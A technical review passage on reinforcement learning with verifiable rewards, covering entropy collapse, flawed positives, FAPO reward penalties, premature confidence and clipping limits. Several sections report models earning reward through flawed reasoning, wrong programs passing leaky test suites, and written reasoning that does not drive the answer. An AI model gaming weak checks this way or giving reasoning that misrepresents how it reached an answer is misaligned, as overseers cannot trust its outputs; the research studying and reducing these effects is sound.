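When a model's outputs become less varied, the model may be avoiding mistakes, dropping valid alternatives, or both. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used mazes in *BODHI* to distinguish these cases, because a move into a wall is clearly invalid. They trained two models on 30,000 worked solutions, then with RLVR on 12,000 mazes, and compared each model before and after RLVR.

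RLVR made Qwen3-8B's routes through the mazes less varied. In 1,000 attempts per maze, the entropy of the positions it visited fell from 2.34 to 1.81. Part of this drop was improvement, because the model also became more certain in corridors, where there is only one way to continue. To test whether improvement explained the whole drop, the researchers changed which moves the model could make and measured how often it solved 500 mazes.

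| Moves allowed | Solved before RLVR | Solved after RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| No moves into walls | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| One move on the shortest path blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Once the software ruled out moves into walls for both versions of the model, the RLVR-trained version solved far fewer mazes than the earlier one. It should have done at least as well if RLVR had only taught it to avoid walls. Saha and colleagues conclude that RLVR had also narrowed the model's choices among valid moves, which would leave it with fewer routes to try.

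This result shows less exploration but not a loss of correct routes, because a valid move can still be a wrong turn. Blocking the shortest path tests the alternatives more directly, because another route was always available. Blocking it reduced the success rate by 50% before RLVR and by 65% after. But so few attempts succeeded that this difference is weak evidence, and the model trained with RLVR still solved slightly more mazes.

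### Different steps in mathematics

Saha and colleagues then looked for the same narrowing in mathematics. They collected about 20,000 responses to 235 AIME questions and used a judge model to merge steps with the same meaning, forming a tree of possible solutions for each question. They had models continue the solution 128 times from each of 200 points in these trees and grouped the continuations by meaning.

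After RLVR, Qwen3-8B produced about two fewer groups of continuations per starting point, and Gemma 3 12B about eight fewer. The share of the most common group rose by 3 and 7 percentage points, respectively. These changes are modest compared with those in ModeBench. The baseline models had already learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, so the comparison measures only what RLVR added. Because the judge grouped continuations by meaning rather than correctness, some of the lost groups may have been mistakes.

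The narrowing extended beyond style to the choice of steps. The researchers gave four pairs of models fixed choices, some between two wordings of the same step and others between two different steps. In all four pairs, the model trained with RLVR had stronger preferences between different steps than the model trained by imitation. In three of the pairs, the gap between the two models was larger for steps than for wordings.

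Yet the narrower models were better at recovering from errors. The average probability that Qwen3-8B would turn back at a dead end in the mazes rose from 0.7% to 15.4% after RLVR. When the researchers inserted a step from an unrelated problem into a mathematics solution, Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer 5.5 percentage points more often after RLVR than before, and Gemma 3 12B 4.2 points more often. A model with fewer alternatives can therefore still recover from errors that would keep it from the right answer, but these tests do not cover flaws that leave the answer correct.

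## Audits of rewarded answers: whether flawed reasoning persists

Reasoning flaws that leave the answer correct do not show up in accuracy or pass@k. Finding them requires reading the reasoning behind rewarded answers. Training produces too many responses for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model check each step.

### Flaw rates during training

Ding and colleagues, whose *FAPO* paper supplied the definition of a flawed positive, first tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on a set of mathematics problems. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged their correct responses and flagged 20–40% as flawed. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct responses stayed at about 30%.

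If accuracy doubles while the share of flawed positives among correct answers stays the same, the model produces twice as many flawed positives and twice as many sound solutions. Exact natural gradient predicts this equal growth for strategies that earn equal rewards. But an average over thousands of problems can't show whether any flawed strategy became locked in. The model might have settled on a flawed method for 30% of the problems and a sound one for the rest, or it might still mix the two on every problem.

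The average can also hide improvement. Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them, and found that flawed positives were most common on the problems it rarely solved. Training lets the model solve more of these hard problems. Suppose 25% of correct responses to easy problems and 50% of correct responses to hard problems are flawed, and 80% of all correct responses are to easy problems. The overall share of flawed responses is then 30%. If the two rates later fall to 20% and 40%, but half the correct responses are now to hard problems, the overall share is still 30%.

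*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers repeated the DAPO recipe with Qwen2.5-32B and had an 8-billion-parameter model check the reasoning behind each correct answer several times. Before training, they split the problems by whether the starting model could solve them at least once in 64 attempts. In both groups, the average share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training.

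However, the rise was slow. After 180 steps of 16 updates each, the model answered many of the easier problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder problems, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound reasoning. The two studies used different models and different judges, so it's unclear why one found a flat share and the other a rising one.

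Wen and colleagues argue that reasoning improves because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often and so has a higher average advantage than flawed reasoning. But the average for flawed reasoning includes responses with wrong answers, so this argument does not explain why training would remove a flaw that leaves the answer correct.

They also recomputed pass@k, counting a problem as solved only if a response had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Under ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up or overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. Some of the starting model's apparent breadth therefore seems to come from correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. The stricter count made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and on Minerva the trained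 model showed no improvement.

### Wrong programs that pass their tests

A programming experiment suggests one reason a flaw rate might stay constant. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks whose few tests let some wrong programs through. Tasks in the full dataset have about three tests each. Zhang trained a second version of the model on the same 250 tasks, but with about 105 tests per task. The two versions differed only in which tests determined the reward, and Zhang repeated each run five times.

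Wrong programs that pass the tests are checker errors, because their final output is wrong. Like flawed positives, they earn reward every time the same mistake is repeated. Their share was already at its long-run level in the first few training steps and did not grow over 400 steps. In two other models, the share stayed flat in one and declined in the other. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests.

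The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions finished 0.20 points apart. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests confirmed real bugs in 48% of them. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had not settled on a single wrong program there. The models were small and the runs were short, so the result may not hold for longer training.

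### What counts as a flaw

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate of flawed reasoning than Ding and colleagues. Xie, Zhao and colleagues sampled about 1,000 responses from Qwen3-8B and had each reasoning step judged separately. Of the 388 responses with correct answers, 194 (50%) contained at least one wrong step, and 18% of all steps in the 388 were wrong. A response can count as flawed because of one slip that the model later corrects, so the 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often the whole method is unsound.

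Judges also miss errors. In Xie and colleagues' sample, the judge accepted every step in 18 responses whose answers were marked wrong. At least one step in each must have been invalid, unless the software misread the answer or the reference answer was wrong.

Over-critical judges cause the opposite problem. Ding and colleagues tested several judges on correct responses whose flaws were already known. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 98% of the flawed responses, but only 69% of those it flagged were flawed, partly because it objected to minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. It therefore flagged 41% more responses than were actually flawed. At that rate, if 28% of responses were flawed, it would flag about 40%. By the same calculation, Qwen3-32B, which produced the main figures, flagged only 7% too many.

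This correction is rough because the excess depends on how common flaws are in the sample. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of sound responses will report a 10% flaw rate even when every response is sound. These false positives could hide part of a real decline in the flaw rate.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people check the flaws in correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards. They sorted 131 flaws into six types.

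| Type of flaw | Count | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked conditions | 34 | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$ |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Striking out the 6s in 16/64 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | 21 | Testing $n = 1, 2, 3$ and concluding "for all $n$" |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing the correct result after steps that do not lead to it |
| Unproved assumptions | 18 | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral |
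| Errors that do not matter | 15 | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ |

Only some of these flaws are strategies that training could lock in. Generalizing from a few cases is a habit that could earn reward on many problems, but getting a sign wrong before taking an absolute value is more likely an accident.

Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from recalled answers, so they had the model answer each problem without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. They think answers memorized during pretraining probably contribute to miracle steps. A model that already has the answer can earn reward with almost any derivation, so the reward does little to favor valid ones.

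### Penalizing flawed positives

If flawed reasoning persists because it earns full reward, reducing that reward should make it rarer. Ding and colleagues first tried giving flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, the same reward as wrong answers. Scores on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first than under ordinary training but ended higher. The researchers concluded that flawed positives help a model that can't yet produce sound solutions and hold it back once it can.

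Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), therefore uses a smaller penalty. A sound correct response earns 1, a flawed one earns $1-\lambda$ and a wrong one earns −1. With the default $\lambda = 1$, a flawed positive earns 0. The usual GRPO formula then turns these rewards into advantages. A flawed positive has a negative advantage when

$$\frac{\text{share of sound responses}}{\text{share of wrong responses}} > \frac{2}{\lambda} - 1$$

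With $\lambda = 1$, the right-hand side is 1. Training therefore reinforces flawed positives while wrong responses outnumber sound ones, and discourages them once sound responses outnumber wrong ones. The switch happens separately for each group, so no one has to choose a training step for it. The table shows three groups of eight responses, starting with the 16/64 example from the introduction.

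| Sound, flawed, wrong | Flawed: ordinary | Flawed: FAPO | Sound: ordinary | Sound: FAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 5 | +1.29 | +0.44 | +1.29 | +1.60 |
| 5, 1, 2 | +0.58 | −0.44 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 7, 1, 0 | 0 | −2.65 | 0 | +0.38 |

Every answer in the last group is correct, so ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from it, while FAPO strongly penalizes the flawed response. Part of FAPO's benefit may come from these extra signals.

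Ding and colleagues also argue that the penalty stabilizes training, because advantages shrink once sound responses outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one. But the advantages of sound responses don't always shrink. With six sound responses, one flawed and one wrong, FAPO gives each sound response an advantage of +0.54, compared with +0.38 in ordinary training.

Running Qwen3-32B as the judge throughout training would be slow, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on its labels. The small judge earned reward for the right verdict and lost some if it placed the error at the wrong step. It slightly outperformed Qwen3-32B on the test of known flaws, and using it added less than 20% to training time.

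They then trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty. For the human check in the last two columns, they read 20 correct responses per model and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: FAPO | Flawed share: ordinary | Flawed share: FAPO | Human check: ordinary | Human check: FAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
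| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so guesses are correct more often than on AIME. It had by far the most flawed positives, and the penalty reduced them only slightly.

The shares of flawed responses are based on judgments by Qwen3-32B, which was also the teacher model for the judge used in training. The trained model may therefore partly have learned to avoid what that judge flags. The human check avoids this problem and found a difference in the same direction, but its counts of 15 and 9 flawed responses out of 60 are too close to rule out chance.

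The results also raise doubts about how useful flawed positives are early in training. In tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 without a penalty. It rose to 34.6 when flawed positives lost their positive advantage at a ratio of two sound responses per wrong one, 36.8 at a ratio of one, and 39.6 at one half, the earliest switch. However, the penalties listed for the ratios of two and one half do not match the paper's formula, which gives $\lambda = 2/3$ and $4/3$, so it's uncertain which values the runs used.

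Grading the reasoning can also create new flaws. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of correct steps before the first error, the model wrote only high-confidence steps and skipped the rest. Mang and colleagues had more success with a grading scheme written for each problem. It reduced miracle steps by 71%, and the share of AIME 2024 problems solved with valid reasoning within 1,024 attempts rose from 27% to 63%.

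These experiments show that the reward affects how many flaws persist. Because the penalty was in place from the start of training, they don't test whether a model can abandon a flawed method it has already settled on.

### Confidence before the reasoning

A model may also choose its answer first and then write reasoning to fit. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, call this *premature confidence*. To detect it, they cut the reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately at each one. They measured confidence at each point as the share of forced answers that matched the model's eventual answer. The reasoning probably contributes to the answer if confidence rises along the way, but probably doesn't if confidence is high from the start.

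For each response, they compute the rank correlation between confidence and position in the reasoning, and call the response prematurely confident if the correlation is below 0.4. They use OpenAI's o3-mini to find flaws. It breaks the reasoning into single statements and checks each one against the question and the earlier statements. It flags misreadings, ignored evidence, contradictions, unsupported claims and final answers that do not follow from the reasoning.

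Gai and colleagues applied both measures to two 32-billion-parameter models. On commonsense questions, 40% of prematurely confident responses contained a flaw, compared with 16% of the others. The rates were 92% and 82% on graduate-level science questions, and 66% and 63% on multi-step stories. Among responses with correct answers, the rates were 10% and 5% on commonsense questions, and 71% and 57% on science questions.

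Premature confidence is a warning sign of flawed reasoning, but a weak one on some tasks, because a model may assign high probability to an easy answer from the start and still write a valid explanation.

### Countdown experiments

Gai and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a number puzzle that is also in ModeBench. In some runs the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only an equation. When the researchers asked one such model to explain its answers, it solved 59 of 100 problems, and its explanations contained 169 flaws. A model that had kept its reasoning solved 98, with 2 flaws. The comparison puts the first model at a disadvantage, because training had never rewarded it for long explanations.

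To discourage premature confidence, the researchers changed the advantage. They cut each response at six points and recorded the share of forced answers that were correct at each one, $c_1$ to $c_6$. They then subtracted a penalty from the response's advantage:

$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength. If the forced answers are always correct, the terms cancel and $P$ is zero. If their accuracy rises evenly from 0 to 1, the bracket is −0.70, so the response gains advantage. A wrong response can also gain advantage if the model could have answered correctly partway through.

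The easy setting used four numbers up to 10 and targets up to 50. The hard one used four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100.

| | Hard: ordinary | Hard: shaped | Easy: ordinary | Easy: shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 19.1% | 61.1% | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Responses with a flaw | 93.5% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Correct responses with a flaw | 23.5% | 9.2% | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The drop in the flaw rate from 93.5% to 45.5% overstates the improvement in reasoning, because in Countdown the monitor counts every wrong final answer as a flaw. Accuracy rose by 42 points, which could account for most of the 48-point drop. The flaw rate among correct responses is a better comparison, and it fell from 23.5% to 9.2%.

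The reward for partial progress could also explain part of the gain in accuracy. To test this, Gai and colleagues applied the new term only to correct responses, and accuracy still rose by 24 points over ordinary training. This supports their view that discouraging premature confidence helps in itself.

However, the effect is surprisingly large. In the hard setting $\eta$ was 0.01, so the term could change an advantage by at most 0.009, whereas ordinary advantages are often around 1. The term would matter most in groups where every ordinary advantage is zero. The paper's appendix also gives ordinary accuracy in this setting as about 30%, not 19.1%. The direction of the result is more credible than the exact figures.

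Gains on other tasks were smaller. On science questions, accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points across three models. In the smallest model, the share of correct responses that contained flaws fell from 58% to 43%.

### Reasoning accessibility

Gai and colleagues found that hard problems encourage premature confidence, even though a model shouldn't be able to guess their answers. They explain this with two factors. *Reasoning utility* is how much more accurate the model is when its confidence builds gradually. *Reasoning accessibility* is how readily it produces such reasoning early in training.

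They estimated utility by training one model to build confidence gradually and another to commit early, then comparing their accuracy. They estimated accessibility by averaging the bracketed term in the penalty formula over responses from a model early in ordinary training. A lower average means that confidence builds more gradually.

They compared four versions of Countdown in two pairs. The first pair had similar utility, and the version with higher accessibility ended with less premature confidence. The second pair, the easy and hard settings above, had similar accessibility, and the version with higher utility ended with less premature confidence. As problems got harder, accessibility kept falling, while utility rose and then fell because the model failed whichever way it reasoned.

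The two factors closely match those in the theory of competing strategies. Accessibility corresponds to a strategy's starting share, and utility corresponds to the difference in success. In both accounts, a better way of reasoning can lose if it starts rare. The Countdown comparison is the most direct evidence that early habits help determine whether training settles on poor reasoning.

This evidence is still limited. Comparing two pairs of tasks can't rule out the effect of other differences between them, and an early score would tend to predict a later one if the habit changed slowly. The score also mixes habit with ability. A model that never finds the correct answer scores zero, and so does one that has it from the start. After ordinary training, the score was −0.018 in the hard setting, where most answers were wrong, and −0.276 in the easy one. If wrong responses scored zero on average,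 the correct ones would average about −0.09 in the hard setting and −0.35 in the easy one. Wrong answers would then explain some, but not all, of the difference between the settings.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide independent support from 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. They measured how much the probability of the model's answer changes when they cut its reasoning short, and whether a second model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question. After RLVR, the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Scores before training predicted scores after it, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62 respectively.

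They also changed how the model reasoned before reward training began. For eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, they first trained the model to imitate a few worked explanations from o3-mini, without the final answers, and then used the same outcome reward as before.

| Worked explanations | Answer's dependence on reasoning | Second model's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
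| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

By the end of training, accuracy had levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50–63% with larger numbers of them. Changing the model's initial behaviour therefore changed the result of training with the same reward. The explanations may also have taught the model how to solve the tasks, so the experiment does not separate the effect of habit from that of ability.

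Reasoning can be valid even if it does not affect the answer. On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first, so the written reasoning may have been unnecessary.

### The missing measurement of entropy

Neither Ding and colleagues nor Gai and colleagues report policy entropy, so any link between entropy collapse and the flaws they found is an inference. No published study appears to have tracked both entropy and flawed reasoning through the same training run. Yu and colleagues came closest in their work on how entropy divides between correct and wrong responses, but they used their judge's verdicts to count strategies among sound responses, not to track the share of flawed responses as entropy fell.

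Ding and colleagues' ordinary runs used clip-higher with an upper limit of 0.28, and the DAPO recipe that Wen and colleagues repeated also used clip-higher. Flawed positives persisted in both, so clip-higher does not eliminate them. These results don't show whether flawed positives persist at high entropy, because raising the limit does not guarantee that entropy stays high. FAPO reduced flaws without changing the clipping limits, which suggests that the reward was a large part of the problem.

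Gai and colleagues used the ordinary limit of 0.2, and one of their results looks like a loss of variety. After ordinary training on hard Countdown, the model solved 19.1% of problems in one attempt and only 24.0% in 128, so it must have been failing the same problems repeatedly. The model trained with the new term solved 61.1% in one attempt and 81.2% in 128. The ordinary model had both flawed reasoning and repeated failures, but pass@k does not measure entropy, and the comparison doesn't show whether the flaws or the repeated failures came first.

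Premature confidence also differs from low policy entropy. A model that always writes the same sound derivation has zero policy entropy, yet it may be unable to answer if someone cuts the derivation short. A model that settles on its answer early may still have high entropy because its explanations vary. Ba and colleagues list premature confidence at a few important decision points as one proposed cause of entropy collapse, but they may mean certainty about the next token rather than the final answer.

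A direct test would train the same model with and without measures that keep entropy high, and have the same judge assess the reasoning in responses with correct answers to the same problems throughout training. It would compare the runs at equal accuracy, because a model that solves more problems may have both lower entropy and fewer flaws. If flawed methods persisted on particular problems only in the low-entropy runs, entropy collapse would be a likely cause. If they persisted equally in both, the more likely cause would be that outcome-based training rewards flawed and sound reasoning equally when the answer is correct.

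## Intervention experiments: clip-higher and the clipping thresholds

Several groups have run part of that test. They trained the same model with and without a method that keeps entropy up, but did not check the reasoning behind its correct answers. The simplest such method is clip-higher, which changes one number in the training settings.

### Why equal limits favor likely tokens

GRPO usually stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% of its starting value, so likely tokens have more room to grow. *DAPO* compares two tokens from successful responses, one with a probability of 0.01 and one with 0.9. The first can rise only to 0.012 before its update stops. The second has a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so training can raise it to 0.999 without reaching the limit. The upper limit also has no effect on any other token that starts above 1/1.2,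 or about 0.83.

Clip-higher typically raises the upper limit to 0.28. The rare token can then reach 0.0128, where, as *UP* (2026) points out, its gradient drops to exactly zero. This ceiling is only 0.0008 higher, but the gains multiply because training measures the ratio afresh for each batch. If the token reached its ceiling every time, ten batches would take it from 1% to 6.2% with a limit of 0.2 and to 11.8% with 0.28. It would pass 50% after 22 batches with the lower limit and after 16 with the higher one.

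In real training, a token's probability rises only when the token appears in a successful response, and with *DAPO*'s 17,000 prompts and batches of 512, the same prompt returns only after about 33 batches. Most of the compounding must therefore happen through shared weights, when a phrase rewarded on one problem becomes more likely on others.

Measurements confirm that clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that training with the DAPO method clipped 35–50% of tokens with probabilities up to 0.4 and 5–15% of those above 0.8. It explains that the ratios of unlikely tokens vary more, so they cross a fixed limit more often.

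Clip-higher has no effect when training uses only one update per batch, because clipping is then inactive. Entropy still fell by about two-thirds when Jin and colleagues trained a model this way, so the upper clipping limit is not the only cause of collapse.

### The original DAPO experiment

*DAPO* introduced clip-higher in March 2025 in a system for training the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 kept entropy from collapsing, and in later runs the researchers found that a slow rise in entropy was associated with better performance. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

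The paper gives scores on AIME 2024 as the researchers added one change after another:

| Change added | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-higher | 38 |
| Penalize overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher accounts for two of the 20 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Its contribution is hard to isolate because the changes may depend on one another. For example, a model with very low entropy produces more groups in which every response earns the same reward, so the last change might have been less effective without clip-higher.

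During training, the model also began to check and revise its earlier steps, which it had almost never done at the start. Preserving entropy might allow new strategies like this, but the researchers did not test whether this one would also have appeared with ordinary clipping. Higher entropy was not always a good sign. When tokens in long responses had too little weight in the update, entropy rose along with gibberish and repetition.

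*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that three methods, including clip-higher, eased entropy collapse to varying degrees.

### The opposite effects of the two limits

*DAPO* changed only the upper limit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what each limit does. For natural gradient, their result adds two terms to the covariance rule:

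$$\Delta H \approx \eta\Big(-\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi, A) + \mathbb{E}\big[A^{-} s\,\mathbf{1}_{r<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[A^{+} s\,\mathbf{1}_{r>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}\big]\Big)$$

Here $s = -\log \pi - H$, which is positive for tokens less likely than average. $A^{+}$ is the advantage when it is positive and zero otherwise, and $A^{-}$ is the size of the advantage when it is negative. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ restricts each average to tokens past the limit in question. (The formula leaves out a factor for how often the model reaches the position.)

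The second term comes from the lower clipping limit, which raises entropy by blocking updates that would make unlikely tokens rarer. The third comes from the upper limit, which lowers entropy by blocking updates that would make unlikely tokens more common.

These directions hold only if the clipped tokens are mostly unlikely ones. Park and colleagues prove that they are when a single token holds nearly all the probability, which means at least 98.7% for a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, like that of the Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but not those where probability is split between two methods, which matter most for strategies. The evidence for those positions is experimental.

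### Random rewards

In ordinary training, the reward and the clipping rule both affect entropy. To separate them, Park and colleagues assigned each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. The advantages are then independent of what the model wrote, so the covariance term averages to zero and, to first order, any steady change in entropy must come from clipping. Chance can also concentrate a policy, as in the urn comparison, but would do so at every clipping setting.

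In these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K questions, with three runs per setting. Entropy fell when both clipping limits were 0.2 and rose when only the upper limit was removed. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and loosening it lowered entropy. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models trained with equal limits.

In the standard setting, then, the upper limit has the stronger effect. This may be partly because a token reaches the upper limit of 1.2 after a smaller change in log-probability (0.18) than it needs to reach the lower limit of 0.8 (0.22). An upper limit of 1/0.8, or 1.25, would match the lower one proportionally. Clip-higher raises the change needed to reach the upper limit to 0.25, so the two limits are closer to balanced.

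As a control, Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with untrained weights, which gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Entropy changed by less than 0.0001 nats over 30 passes through the data. The formula predicts this, because no token is much less likely than average. They had to tighten the limits to 0.02 because ratios almost never reached 0.2.

Rewards assigned by coin flip can't favor sound reasoning over flawed reasoning, so the entropy lost in these runs shows that clipping can strengthen a model's existing preferences whether or not they are sound. Clip-higher weakens this bias, but it raises the limit on probability increases equally for rare flawed steps and rare sound steps in correct responses.

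Random rewards sometimes improve benchmark scores too, and researchers disagree about whether clipping is the reason. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly affects entropy and does not explain the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of an OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, and trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The gain depends on the starting model, so higher accuracy under random rewards is weak evidence about clipping, and the change in entropy is much better evidence.

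### The same limits with true rewards

To check the theory with the AdamW optimizer, Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B one update with true rewards and then made four identical copies. Each copy received the same second update except for the clipping, which used no limits, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. On average, the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Together they lowered it by 0.0009. This combined effect is small, but it comes from a single update, and their full training runs made 16 updates from every batch.

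In full runs with true rewards, each clipping limit moved entropy in the same direction as before. However, entropy now fell even without the upper limit, whereas under random rewards it had risen without that limit. The likely explanation is the covariance term, which random rewards had removed. Upper clipping therefore seems to speed up a fall that true rewards would cause anyway.

Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

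| Clipping | Pass@32 | Accuracy on one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper clipping limit helped the model solve more problems within 32 attempts (pass@32), with almost no change in its accuracy on a single attempt. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. On MATH500, though, pass@32 fell slightly, and its standard deviation across the three runs grew from 1.2 to 11.3 points, so at least one run probably went badly.

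### Final entropy under five settings

Jin and colleagues changed the limits in training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch and true rewards. Entropy started at 0.366 nats.

| Setting | Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Clip-higher | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 |
| Looser lower limit | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Tighter lower limit | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 |
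| No clipping | none | none | 0.067 |

All four changes moved entropy in the direction Park and colleagues would predict. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and loosening it lowered entropy. Removing both limits raised entropy slightly overall, which fits the upper limit having the stronger effect. Clip-higher had by far the largest effect and was the only setting where entropy ended higher than it started.

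Raising the upper limit slightly produced eight times as much entropy as removing clipping altogether, possibly because clip-higher keeps the lower limit, which stops training from reducing the probabilities of unlikely tokens too far in one batch. Without any clipping, those probabilities can rise further after a success but also fall further after a failure. Loosening the lower limit alone changed final entropy by only 0.002, but the default run had already lost 95% of its entropy, so there was little left to lose. The lower limit may matter more when the upper one is loose, though Jin and colleagues did not test removing only the upper limit.

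Park and colleagues saw entropy fall under that combination with true rewards, on a different model and easier problems. A modest increase in the upper limit can therefore make entropy grow in one setting, even though removing the limit entirely does not stop entropy from falling in another.

### Drift and late instability

Jin and colleagues' main objection to clip-higher is that it does not regulate entropy directly, so entropy may drift up or down. The method does not measure or correct entropy. Its upper limit only changes which updates count, and the combined effect of those updates on entropy depends on the model, the problems and the number of updates per batch.

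Cui and colleagues saw training with clip-higher become unstable in its later stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes a run in which clip-higher delayed entropy collapse long enough to look like a cure but did not prevent it. A short experiment may therefore not show whether clip-higher prevents collapse or only delays it.

Adjusting the lower limit instead carries a similar risk. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of lower and upper limits. Entropy mostly changed gradually from one setting to the next, but when they tightened the lower limit from 0.15 to 0.1, it exploded at all three values of the upper limit. They suggest that training may have a stable and an unstable regime, in which case a setting that works well could be close to one that fails.

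Tighter clipping does not necessarily make training more stable either. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, in two 4-billion-parameter models, tighter clipping suppressed more of the tokens whose probabilities had moved far but did not improve stability.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with Gradient-Preserving Perspective* that a fixed higher limit has the side effect of giving more room to fairly likely tokens as well as rare ones. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the first earns reward. With a limit of 0.2, the first token's probability can rise to 72%, which leaves an entropy of 0.59 nats. With 0.28, it can rise to 77%, which leaves 0.54 nats, so clip-higher allows entropy to fall further at this position.

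### Flexible and gradient-preserving limits

Chen and colleagues' remedy is an upper limit that shrinks as the token becomes more likely. They set it to $\alpha\pi + \beta$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability and $\alpha$ is negative. A token that started at $\pi_{\text{old}}$ can then rise to

$$\pi \le \frac{(1+\beta)\,\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The table compares the ceilings for illustrative values of $\alpha = -0.4$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

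| Starting probability | Limit of 0.2 | Limit of 0.28 | Flexible limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.0139 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | no ceiling | no ceiling | 0.93 |

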